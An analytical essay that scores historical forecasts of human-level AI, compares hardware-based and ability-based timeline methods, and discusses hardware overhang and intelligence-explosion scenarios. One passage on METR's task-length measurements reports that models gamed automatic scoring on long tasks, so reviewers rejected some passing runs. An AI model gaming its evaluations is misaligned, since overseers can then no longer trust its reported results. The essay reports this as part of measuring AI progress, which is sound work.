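| Hofstadter (2008): probably no singularity for a couple of centuries | An intelligence explosion before about 2200 | Open, but he has given it up |
| Chalmers (2010): surprising if human-level AI came within three decades | A machine as intelligent as an average person before about 2040 | Open |

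Good's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were clearly wrong. In 2000, the machine that had beaten the world chess champion could only play chess. At the end of 2021, DeepMind's Gopher, one of the strongest language models, could not design its successor. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ended in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, but he had also said that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, which is still four years away.

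### What AI can do in late 2026

The open rows depend on how close present systems are to human level. In mathematics they are far beyond the average person. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof of its generalised form in the proof-checking language Lean, and verified progress on the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name solved 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research.

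The research group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures as of October 2026. The strongest models probably succeed half the time on tasks of 16 hours (two working days) or more, and 80% of the time on tasks of three to four hours. However, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed, because the models had gamed the scoring. METR (2026) had already warned in January that few tasks in its collection were still too hard for the newest models, so it can no longer measure the strongest models well.

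AI has also become good at forecasting. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI before.

The same models make mistakes that most people would not. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected short tasks that at least one of several recent models had failed, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote variants of each task and kept only the unambiguous tasks that at least three of four people had solved, which left 136 families of four prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each.

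Most of that fall occurs because even a small error rate compounds over repeated answers. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get sixteen answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, has that accuracy but got all sixteen right 92.4% of the time, because nearly all its errors are on a few prompts that it almost always gets wrong. Weaker models also make errors on prompts they usually get right.

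People also made mistakes. A single rater solved the 136 original prompts 90.8% of the time, even though the selection had already removed the prompts people found hardest. Someone who erred at random at that rate would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not have people repeat the tasks, so there is no matching human figure to compare with the models' 85.8%. The exam is good evidence that people and machines have different strengths and weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the machines are less reliable overall.

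Kelly and colleagues found that about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and that more computation barely helped with those. When they reduced the reasoning effort of the model Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision. Moravec had based his whole estimate of the brain's computing power on vision, the one ability he thought engineers understood well enough to judge how much computation it required.

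In late 2026, people in the field disagreed about whether human-level AI had arrived. In September, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI believed artificial general intelligence was here. Two months later, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Two founders of DeepMind also place general AI in the future. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects general AI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Digg reported that in November Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028.

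Chalmers defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human. An average person could not do Epoch AI's work without training either, so there is a respectable case that AI is already here by his definition, though not by Hassabis's stricter one. It seems fairest to count Kurzweil's and Chalmers's forecasts as still open, although Kurzweil's date now looks far more plausible than it did in 2010.

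### Did brain-level machines become cheap?

The price of hardware is easier to check than human-level intelligence. Epoch AI measures AI chips in bit-operations, counting one operation on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, as 16. By the end of 2025, an average dollar spent on these chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, slightly less than Moravec's figure of 10^14 for the brain. At recent growth rates, $1,000 would have reached his figure in early 2026. If his $1,000 means 1998 dollars, which were worth about twice as much, it happened a year or two earlier.

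This is a remarkable result for a forecast that extrapolated over a factor of 200,000. The comparison somewhat favors Moravec, though, because the figures are peak speeds and leave out the rest of the computer, and because multiplying short numbers is easier than the general instructions he had in mind. He also thought that a brain needs memory in proportion to its speed, which came to 100 million megabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, an expensive card for video games, has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less.

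Kurzweil did worse. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2020, but in 2025 it bought only about a hundredth of that. He also expected $1,000 to buy the power of a thousand human brains by 2030. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, it will buy less than a ten-thousandth of that. He was much closer on supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10^16 calculations a second around 2010. Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

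Both predictions behind Kurzweil's date for AI have turned out wrong. A dollar buys far less computing power than he predicted, and neuroscientists have no working model of the whole human brain, or even of a mouse's. If human-level AI still arrives by 2029, his date will have been right even though people got there in a different way than he expected.

### Who paid for the computing power?

Companies train the leading models in data centres, and how much computing power they can buy depends on their budgets as well as on chip prices. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing power per dollar of those chips has grown only 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

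Epoch AI's sales data show how much of the growth came from spending. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The table splits the growth between spending and cheaper computing on a logarithmic scale. Its last row uses the yearly growth of training compute and of training costs from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In that row, the factor for cheaper computing is the growth in compute divided by the growth in costs.

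| Measure | Growth in computing power | From more spending | From cheaper computing | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to late 2025 | 40-fold | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 75% |
| Chips sold per year, 2024 to 2025 | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 43% |
| Training compute of leading language models, per year | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 78% |

Spending explains about three quarters of the growth in two of the rows. The exception is 2024 to 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips came into wide use and cheaper computing contributed slightly more than spending. Price-performance tends to jump like this when buyers move to a new generation of chips, so a forecaster who looks at a single year can easily misjudge how much each factor contributes.

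Over a longer period, the price trend explains only part of the growth in training compute. In Epoch AI's list of models, AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012 and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, about five million times as much. A doubling of price-performance every two years would have given a factor of 32 over that decade, and even Moravec's fastest rate, a doubling every year, only about 1,000. Epoch AI has also split the recent growth in training compute into its physical causes. Each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Faster chips account for about 27% of the combined growth.

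Individual companies have expanded their computing even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025.

Moravec thought nobody would spend a supercomputer on imitating one person, and concluded that AI research had to wait until computing became affordable. But the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, the site could run about 15 million human brains.

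In the same essay, he wrote that a robot's education can be copied, so big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, could do the training and pass the results on to cheap machines. Companies now build and sell AI much as he described, though the factor of a thousand was much too low. The idea also removes his reason for waiting, because a company can sensibly spend billions on the training machine if millions of customers share the result.

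If Moravec had followed this thought through, his forecast might have been worse. He expected the biggest supercomputers to exceed the brain's computing power by about 2008, and a forecaster who assumed that somebody would pay for one could have predicted human-level AI for that year. Moravec's date left out both investors' willingness to spend far more than $1,000, which makes AI come sooner, and the enormous amount of computation that training requires, which makes it come later. These omissions partly cancel, which nobody in 1998 had reason to expect.

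Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautions that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. If that lag holds for general AI, a home computer could run it within a year or so of its first appearance in a data centre. Moravec's forecast would then be right about where people use such a program but not about where they make it.

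### How the doubters did

Lanier gave few dates. There is no sign of his planet of helpdesks. He claimed that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if software kept progressing as slowly as it had since the 1950s, but it has progressed faster. He was right that Moore's law would need help from new ideas, and the transformer was one.

Lanier's complaint that software breaks before it bends only partly fits the new systems. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is a kind of bending. Yet the failures can be oddly specific. In one family of four spatial puzzles with the same logic, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly solved the other three.

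Little of Hofstadter's couple of centuries has passed. He doubted that there would be a singularity, so a human-level system in 2028 would not refute him unless it led to an intelligence explosion. But it would disprove his reason for doubt, that intelligence is too complex for people to build soon. He abandoned that reason himself in 2023.

Chalmers's forecast is harder to judge, because he said only that he would be "surprised" by human-level AI within three decades. If Hassabis and Legg are right, it will arrive more than ten years before that period ends. That would not necessarily show that Chalmers was wrong, because he gave no probability, and events with a one in ten chance still happen a tenth of the time. It would be consistent with his other estimate, a better than even chance of AI before 2100. His claim that software was the bottleneck in 2010 also seems right, at least for language,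 because the networks of that time needed hundreds of times more computation than a transformer to reach the same result.

### What a correct date would prove

These forecasts cannot be fully scored yet, and they vary widely. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collected answers to the question of when computers would be as capable as the brain. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said "soon", reasoning that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. Kurzweil said 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason as fluently as people. Rodney Brooks said well over 100 years, though he had changed the question to include consciousness. The economist Robin Hanson said two to four centuries, or about one century if people learned to emulate brains.

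Forecasters have proposed so many dates that one will probably be close by chance, so a close forecast doesn't by itself show that the method behind it was good. If twenty people each picked a year between 2000 and 2100 at random, the chance that at least one of them landed within two years of the true date would be 64%.

A fairer test counts the misses too. Suppose a sound method gives a date within five years of the correct one half the time, while a random pick does so 11% of the time. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's success multiplies the odds that hardware extrapolation is a sound method by 4.6. Good's date, Yudkowsky's date and Vinge's thirty-year date would all be more than five years out, and each miss multiplies the odds by 0.56. Together the four results multiply the odds by 0.8, which barely changes them. But if we take Vinge's date to be his outer limit of 2030,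 the factor becomes almost 7. The record is too short to show whether the method is sound, since the result depends so much on how one reads a single sentence from 1993. The forecasters also borrowed from one another and looked at the same price curves, so their results are not really independent.

The intermediate predictions are more informative, because a forecaster who is right for the stated reason should also be right about the steps along the way. Moravec's curve predicted processor prices well, but this is good evidence only that he understood those prices. Kurzweil predicted two such steps, cheap computing at 10^16 calculations a second and models of the whole brain. Both are overdue, the first by about six years, which should count against his method even if 2029 proves to be the right year.

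## Do forecasts that also count software progress escape the objection?

Forecasters can also try to predict software progress. In a study last updated in 2016, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, explained why the foundation gave very little weight to forecasts that compare computers with brains. Most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle, and every adjustment he had seen forecasters make for its difficulty "seems to have been pulled from one's gut". He saw no clear way to extrapolate progress in algorithms as one can extrapolate operations per second.

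Four years later his colleague Ajeya Cotra tried, posting *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), a long forecast with a quantitative model. She warned readers that its conclusions were not yet the foundation's institutional view.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford to train it. Her method, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains it, comes down to four steps:

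1. Estimate the training compute that such a model would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement each year as methods improve.
3. Project the price of computation and the amount a developer will spend.
4. Find the year in which affordable compute reaches the lowered requirement.

This corrects Moravec's mistake of estimating the cost of a machine that can run a mind instead of the cost of the training that produces one. But the first step depends on a number that nobody knows. Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and considered six estimates of that amount, which she called "biological anchors".

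One estimate of the training compute is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Another is what a single brain performs from birth to age 32, which she adjusted upwards because engineers usually do worse than nature. Three others assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain. She multiplied that rate by the number of training examples and the length of each example. The sixth uses a similar calculation but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

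Cotra called the length of an example the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be a second for predicting the next word and months for running a business. In round figures, 10^16 operations per second times 10^13 examples times a horizon of 10^5 seconds (about a day) is 10^34 FLOP. Cotra allowed horizons from one second to a billion seconds and considered this her largest uncertainty. It is an uncertainty about software, because the horizon depends on how the model learns, so the estimate of how much hardware AI needs already includes a guess about the method.

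For the second step, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, with a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. The combined model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

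### How far the software assumption moves the date

A simplified version of the forecast shows how the parts combine. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10^34, which is 12 billion times as much, or about 33.5 doublings. If better algorithms and cheaper chips each halve the cost of training every two and a half years, each contributes 0.4 doublings a year. Growth in spending adds 0.5, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, 33.5 doublings take about 26 years, so training runs would reach the median in 2048.

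The table repeats this calculation for every anchor and for two other rates of software progress. The best-known study of language models later estimated a halving time of eight months, based on results from 2012 to 2023.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date with no software progress | Date if the requirement halves every 2.5 years | Date if it halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
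| One lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2035 | 2031 | 2027 |
| Network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2050 | 2041 | 2033 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2054 | 2044 | 2034 |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2059 | 2048 | 2036 |
| Network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2069 | 2054 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2083 | 2064 | 2045 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The simplified version leaves out her limits on progress and spending, which would delay the latest dates, and the fast growth she expected before 2025, which would make all the dates earlier.

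On the medium-horizon anchor, faster software progress brings the date forward by twelve years. Raising the requirement more than three-hundredfold, from the medium horizon to the long one, delays it by only six. The difference arises because an error in the yearly rate compounds, while an error in the requirement counts only once. Bostrom was therefore right that a forecast can hold up despite a large mistake about the brain. The repaired argument is much more sensitive to the speed of software progress, for which Cotra had the least data. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019, equivalent to halving the compute required about every 15 months. She assumed that future progress would be slower.

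### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long before disowned his own forecast from Moore's law, thought Cotra's correction left the main fault in place. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, he argued that the date of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. They can learn from the brain what evolution needed with its own method, but they can infer little from that about what an unknown method will need.

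He compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. They also use computation differently. The comparison is a little unfair, since more computation has repeatedly improved learning programs and more electricity by itself has not, but it does show that matching the brain on one resource is not enough to predict when an invention will arrive.

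Yudkowsky also proposed a test. If the computation required halves every two to three years, methods from 2006 should match the systems of 2021 when given about fifty times as much computation. He thought this was obviously false, because researchers in 2006 could hardly train networks of more than a few layers, and extra computation would not have helped them much. Later experiments with LSTMs support him, because the older design fell further behind as training runs grew, and a fixed yearly saving cannot describe a gap that grows with scale.

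He was also suspicious of the date itself. He repeats a joke, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away. In 2016, Muehlhauser had noticed that the typical forecast seemed to have moved back by about a year for every year that passed. Cotra's median year, 2050, was also the median answer in a survey of the most cited AI scientists that Muehlhauser described. That agreement could mean that Cotra's model and the scientists were both right, or that a forecaster with many uncertain numbers to choose tends to settle on the ones that give a respectable answer.

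### The replies

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents reply, correctly, that the model already includes software progress and gives a wide range of dates. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* interprets the dispute as being about the kind of progress. Cotra allowed for ordinary improvements to existing methods but not for a quite different method. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, conceded on his blog Cold Takes that a breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner than the model implied. He did not think the model should be read as pinpointing the most likely year.

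The wide range is a weaker defence than it seems, because it comes from averaging anchors that differ by a factor of 10^13, and at most one of them can be right. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, mainly criticised this "ecumenical" approach. If none of the anchors describes how people will build AI, adding more does not help.

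Carl Shulman, who with Sandberg in 2010 had called the link between hardware and AI performance fairly weak, gave the best defence of counting computation. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasts should focus on whatever has changed most, and that more hardware helps people find better software. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers makes new discoveries every year, so algorithms can improve a great deal even when the number of people working on them barely grows. She also asked whether the 1960s chatbot Eliza could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

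Another commenter, Mark Xu, answered that each method improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new methods mostly raise that point. Performance can then keep rising with computation as one method replaces another. Kosoy found it suspicious that the same relation between performance and computation should hold across very different methods. Their disagreement is about the second premise. Xu's account holds if researchers find each new method soon after computers are powerful enough to use it, but growth in computing power does not guarantee that they will.

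The last reply is that a decision-maker needs probabilities from somewhere, and a flawed model may be better than none. Yudkowsky's answer was to admit that one's probabilities are intuitive and to expect little warning. That is honest, but it gives a foundation planning its grants nothing to check or correct. With Cotra's model, a critic can at least replace one number and see how the forecast changes.

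### The same objection with the opposite conclusion

Much of this repeats what the three critics had said. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the bottleneck was software and that hardware was a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky added that the hardware requirement falls as people learn more, so even the modest claim that AI must wait for brain-level machines is doubtful.

Yudkowsky also thought that estimates based on today's methods or on evolution's would tend to put AI too late, because knowledge accumulates and developers look for the easiest route. Lanier and Hofstadter had started from the same ignorance about software and expected a long delay, but ignorance alone supports neither conclusion. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the current method, scaled up, would eventually work. He doubted that it would, and when his imaginary opponents asked how an estimate could be both too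 high and possibly too low, he conceded that they had a point.

### How Cotra's dates moved

Cotra's forecast soon moved in the direction Yudkowsky expected. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% and the median at about 2050. Her new median was 2040, eighteen years away instead of thirty, which breaks Platt's rule. In 2026, while working at METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the predictions about software engineering she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

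Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, concludes that most of the report's disputed assumptions turned out right, including that larger training runs would keep producing better AI. But it no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's point about method still holds, because the hard part was estimating how much computation AI needs and Cotra got that seriously wrong.

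The simplified model suggests that the yearly rates can account for most of the error. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, because companies spent far more than Cotra expected. Her assumptions about prices and spending allow only 0.9 doublings a year. Using the faster growth in compute but keeping her original rate for software moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2034. Using the eight-month halving for software as well moves it to 2031. At those rates, a transformative model in 2027 would imply a requirement of about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, between her lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Such an early arrival would not show whether any of the anchors was right, because they span thirteen orders of magnitude and almost any answer would fall within that range.

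Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, but less clearly right about the reason. He suspected that the abilities of a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far above GPT-3's. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with larger transformers and reinforcement learning, an approach much closer to the one Cotra modelled than to a wholly new method.

### Forecasts from what AI can do

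Most forecasters now start from the measured abilities of AI systems instead of comparisons with brains. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of its leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo, has praised Cotra's model, but *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that he improved it mainly by discarding the anchors and using his own estimate of the compute required.

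The group's earlier forecasts relied on METR's measurements of task length. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025.

To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster has to choose a threshold. Suppose the best model manages 16-hour tasks in October 2026, and AI can replace programmers once it manages tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. Those tasks are 125 times as long, so reaching them takes about seven doublings. If each doubling takes 135 days, AI gets there in the spring of 2029. If each takes 210 days, it gets there in the autumn of 2030. If the threshold is one working month instead, AI reaches it by early 2028 at the faster rate.

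Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before coding counts as fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required length from three years to one, based on judgement rather than measurement. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear whether any finite task length would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings in task length would keep getting faster.

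The starting point is uncertain too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's figure suggests when checking the result is easy and takes few resources. The author had expected a factor of four. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the length AI can handle is only a half to a third of METR's figure. The gap between the two kinds of work is at least fortyfold, or about two years of progress at the 2025 rate.

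Benchmark scores have similar problems, because a test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and scores can rise without much practical effect. When Cotra reviewed her predictions for 2025 on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Lifland and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how much AI speeds up the engineers who build it. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after eighteen months, and the engineers work five times as fast. This measure is closer to the subject of the forecast, since an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research. But somebody still has to decide how large a speed-up would mean that human engineers are no longer needed.

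### The forecast of November 2026

In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They then forecast when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The table gives the dates from their different methods.

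| What they extrapolated | Date for automated researchers |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to do, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a combined benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

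The methods' agreement is less impressive than it looks because they share evidence. Several use reports from AI companies' own staff, and METR's estimate influenced the authors most. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, AI's share would be only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic does have some reason to be careful about what it tells investors, and it warns in its stock-market filing, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*, that it may imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

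Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. Such a surprise is a reason to change the forecast, but also to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the failure and reached no strong conclusion. Their February date comes from the same model, restricted to the few runs that showed such a speed-up by November.

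The forecasts have also moved in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* records that one group member's median forecast for the arrival of AI better than top experts was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Some of those changes followed corrections to the group's models rather than news about AI. In November 2026, the group put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that estimate to 75%, and by November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

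### Where the second premise went

Forecasts based on a trend in AI abilities avoid much of the critics' objection. They don't need an estimate of the brain's computing power or a division of progress into hardware and software, because a model that completes a longer task already has the software to do so. Lanier complained in 2000 that faster machines were not producing better programs. Forecasters can check every few months whether that is still true by measuring the programs themselves.

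But these forecasts still rely on the disputed premise in two places. The forecaster has to assume that some score on the measured tasks corresponds to human-level AI or to an automated researcher, much as Moravec assumed that some number of instructions per second corresponds to a mind. Past inventions, such as training models to reason at length, also contributed to the trend, so extending it assumes that people or AI systems will keep finding new ones at the same rate. If the next step depends on a rare idea, the trend can flatten without warning.

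These assumptions are less harmful than the old one because the extrapolations cover a few years, while Moravec's covered two decades. Lowering the required task length from three years to one changes the date by only about seven months at the 2025 rate, whereas a different guess about software moved Cotra's medium-horizon date by twelve years. A forecast for 2027 will also be tested soon enough for the people who made it to learn from the result.

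## What follows if software is the bottleneck?

If software is the bottleneck, we have reason to expect human-level AI later than Moravec did. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that in that case it should also arrive more suddenly. Sandberg's explanation, in *Why early singularities are softer*, depends on how much computing power will be available when the first human-level AI appears.

If the software is easy, developers will build a human-level AI as soon as anyone can afford a machine that can run it. That machine will be close to the largest a rich project can buy, with little computing power to spare for a second copy. People can run more AIs, or faster ones, only as hardware improves, so the intelligence explosion begins at roughly the pace of Moore's law.

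If an essential idea is missing, chip makers keep improving processors while researchers look for it. By the time somebody finds it, the best machines are much more powerful than one human-level AI requires. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Developers can use it to run many copies of the AI at once, a faster copy or a larger version, and these can start designing better AI immediately. Salamon (2011) likewise expected that if the software came late, existing hardware might be able to run it at far more than human speed.

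### A ten-year delay

Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that in 2040 a project can just afford to run one human-level AI at human speed. If the software is ready that year, the project can run two copies in 2042, four in 2044 and 32 in 2050. If the software takes ten years longer, the project goes from no copies to 32 in 2050. If it takes twenty years longer, the project starts with 1,024 copies in 2060.

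Either way, the project has 32 copies in 2050 and 64 in 2052, so the delay doesn't lead to more AI in the end. An early start would probably lead to more, because the first copies would have spent ten years helping to improve AI. But with the delay, people lose the years when they could have learned from a few slow, expensive systems before having to deal with many.

Sandberg thought this made a late arrival dangerous. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared. Developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to neglect safety. He considered slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to. He also considered speeding up brain emulation so that it arrived before the hardware was plentiful, but recognised that neuroscience could stall too and leave the same overhang. That seems to have happened,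 because there are now enough AI chips to run emulated people, but nobody can make an emulation.

He expected a long delay because ideas in AI build on one another and extra researchers cannot speed them up much. But this also weakens his case for a sudden explosion, since many AI copies may not be able to speed them up much either. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, discuss the same problem using a rule from earlier models of AI progress, in which doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as making each one work 1.6 times as fast. By that rule, 10,000 people do in one year what 1,000 do in five.

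Running one copy 32 times as fast solves part of this problem, because it can take the steps in order and would do about a month's thinking in a day. However, an experiment that takes a data centre a week would still take a week.

### Training leaves room for many copies

Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would need all the computing power its makers could afford just to run. With deep learning, they need most of that power to train it. Once training ends, the same chips can run a huge number of copies, so there can be a hardware overhang even if the software doesn't lag behind the hardware.

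The figures for Chinchilla show how large this overhang can be. Training took about six operations per parameter for each of 1.4 trillion tokens, while running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Chips that finish the training in 100 days could therefore produce 4.2 trillion tokens in the next 100, enough for about 49,000 copies each writing ten tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out, so for a given training time the number of copies depends on the amount of training text. With 15 trillion training tokens, as for Llama 3, and the same 100 days of training, the chips could run about 520,000 copies. The real numbers would be lower, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

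Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a similar figure in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that the hardware used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect this to rise to many millions within a few years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ only thousands. Eth and Davidson are among the second paper's 22 authors, so the two estimates are not independent.

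The condition about running costs matters because, as Eth and Davidson point out, the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, so the start would be gradual, as Sandberg expected if such AI arrived early. That might not last long, because the price of a given AI ability has recently fallen about 13-fold a year.

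Greenblatt and Mallen mention another kind of overhang, in factory capacity rather than idle chips. When they wrote, AI used only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips. A developer with an impressive enough system could attract the money to buy much of the rest without waiting for new factories. AI chip production could double between two and three times before filling the existing lines.

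### Software that improves gradually

The case for a sudden late arrival also assumes that AI stays far below human level until somebody finds the missing idea. Bostrom has likewise suggested that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. Thorstad calls such suggestions restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis rather than arguments for it.

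If software improves gradually, a large hardware overhang does not have to cause a sudden change. By the time the first fully human-level system appears, developers will already have been running millions of copies of a slightly weaker one. Sandberg wrote that it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth, but gradual software improvement would allow one.

So far, events look more like this than like either of his scenarios. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's power in 2005. If his estimate is roughly right, the software is two decades late and the overhang is very large. Yet AI's abilities have grown each year, through many improvements in methods and data as well as larger training runs.

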